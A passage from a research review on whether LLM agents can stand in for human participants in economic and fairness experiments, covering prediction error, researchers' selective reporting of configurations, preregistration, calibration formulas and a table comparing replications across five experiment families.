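Because his human sample was small, Cummins also measured how well people predict other people. He repeatedly split the 85 respondents in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, with a median error of 0.24. The simulations predicted the same correlations with a median error of 0.26, so a typical configuration did nearly as well as a second group of about 40 people. This supports simulation, although it partly reflects how imprecise estimates from 40 people are.

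On average, 45% of the configurations beat the human half in a given split, but at least one did so in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who tried them all and reported only the winner could therefore almost always claim, misleadingly, that agents predict people better than other people do. The configuration that won most often gave the model no demographic information, so it was not simulating particular respondents.

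Random variation between runs does not explain these differences well, because the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero produced correlations as widely spread as those of the full set.

This is the same problem as translation hacking, and the standard remedy is for researchers to register their design before collecting data. *A validity-guided workflow* calls this essential and asks researchers to label broader robustness checks as exploratory in advance. But registration protects less against bias in agent studies than in human ones, because recruiting hundreds of people takes weeks and money, while a researcher can run a whole agent study in an afternoon and register the design after seeing the result. Registration is more credible when nobody yet has the human results that the agents are supposed to match.

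### The case for and against replacing people

The most modest defence of surrogate use avoids many of these objections because people still provide the evidence. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to examine a study design before real participants see it, an approach Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". Agents can expose confusing instructions or help a researcher choose between designs. A bad simulation wastes a pilot study but does not lead to a false published claim about people. It is less clear how useful the approach is for choosing hypotheses. The false positives found by Cui and colleagues suggest that statistical significance among agents is a poor basis for that choice, but the correlation of 0.85 in the study by Hewitt and colleagues suggests that agents can at least rank effects by size.

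A more ambitious defence relies on detailed information about individuals. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeated 80% of her answers, an agent with this score would match 68% of her answers. These agents are given far more information than one told only that it is a college student.

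Accurate answers can still produce wrong conclusions if the errors follow a pattern. If agents slightly overestimated how much women give in a dictator game and slightly underestimated how much men give, the average gift would be right and most individual predictions close, but the study would report a gender gap that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Regressions using those labels produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

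To rule out such errors, a researcher would have to compare agents with people in the very study she hopes to run without people. Statistical calibration is a way out of this bind. She collects answers from some people and from their simulated counterparts, then uses the average difference to correct a much larger simulated sample:

corrected average = average of all agents + average of (person − matching agent).

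If 5,000 agents give away 46% on average, and 200 people give 28% where their counterparts give 45%, the correction is −17 points and the estimate is 29%. For this to work, the 200 people have to be a random sample of the population she wants to describe. The agents then cannot bias the result, but they may not add much to it either. With unlimited agents and the best weighting, n people provide as much precision as

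n / (1 − r²)

people would alone, where r is the correlation between people's answers and their agents'. At r = 0.8, 200 people are worth about 556. In Cummins's simulations, no configuration's correlation with respondents' scores exceeded 0.40, and at that level 200 people are worth only 238.

*Large Language Models* (2024), which treats simulation as a problem of measurement error, similarly argues that simulated subjects should amplify human samples, not replace them. Even this is difficult in group experiments because the unit is a whole group, so the researcher would need human groups and simulated groups that match member by member. Deck and colleagues gave all their agents the same student persona, so individual agents cannot be matched to individual human participants.

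When a replication is used for comparison, the model itself is under study, so the agents do not need to resemble people and large numbers of runs are less of a problem. Memorization is still a threat, because a model may follow a fairness norm in a game it has read about and drop it in an unfamiliar one. The choice of configuration is also a threat, because a researcher looking for a fair or selfish model can often find a prompt that produces one.

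### How the five families compare

A mismatch between human and agent results can be attributed to the agents only to the extent that the replication preserved the original experiment. Across the five families of experiment, researchers most often tested the choice of model, the persona and the wording. They rarely tested payment or the rules of interaction, although group deliberation depends heavily on both. The questionnaires on dividing goods lost the least in replication, because the people who answered them had no money at stake and did not interact. The table covers the main replications in each family.

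| Part | Experiment | Carried over | Changed | How researchers tested the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Justice | Groups of five in a student role | Models replaced students | Varied the models and the language, not the persona's content |
| | Ultimatum and dictator | Roles of the players | Bare models, personas or measured traits replaced people | Compared these with one another and with steering |
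| | Punishment | Each person's age, gender and traits | Four agents for each person | Ran agents with and without personas |
| | Public goods | Groups of four | Agents with biographies, memories and plans | Added components to the agent in stages |
| | Dividing goods | Planner or recipient | Repeated runs of each model | Compared models, and planners with and without a share |
| Instructions | Justice | Principles and income tables | No comprehension test or questions | No test |
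| | Ultimatum and dictator | Usually the rules | Some reworded or left out the rules | Ten neutral wordings and eight system prompts |
| | Punishment | Rules and 60 rounds | Prompts replaced screens | Only an indirect comparison with another team's prompt |
| | Public goods | Rules and payoffs | Some prompts suggested how to think | Ran agents with and without these prompts |
| | Dividing goods | Most of the wording | One problem per prompt for planners | New stories for recipients, but not for people |
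| Incentives | Justice | Payoff arithmetic | A stated balance replaced cash | No test |
| | Ultimatum and dictator | Sums to divide | Imaginary money | Varied the amount and unit |
| | Punishment | Price of punishing | Points with no cash value | No test in this game |
| | Public goods | Endowments and multiplier | Imaginary money | No test |
| | Dividing goods | Imaginary goods | Nothing important | Not needed |
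| Interaction | Justice | Discussion and unanimous secret vote | Fixed turns, a ten-round limit and reminders to vote | No test |
| | Ultimatum and dictator | Separate decisions | A program sometimes supplied the offer | Compared separate agents with one model playing both roles |
| | Punishment | Computer-simulated players | Nothing important | Not needed |
| | Public goods | A shared pool | Agents moved one at a time | No separate test |
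| | Dividing goods | No interaction | Nothing | Not needed |
| Elicitation | Justice | Rankings and votes | A two-stage ballot replaced paired votes | No test |
| | Ultimatum and dictator | Offers, acceptances and rejections | A fixed answer format | Little testing |
| | Punishment | Ratings before and after the choice | Written numbers replaced clicks on a grid | Removed the emotion question |
| | Public goods | Amount contributed | Agents told a moderator agent | No test |
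| | Dividing goods | Proposals or judgments of shares | A format that a program could read | Compared formats, menus and types of question |
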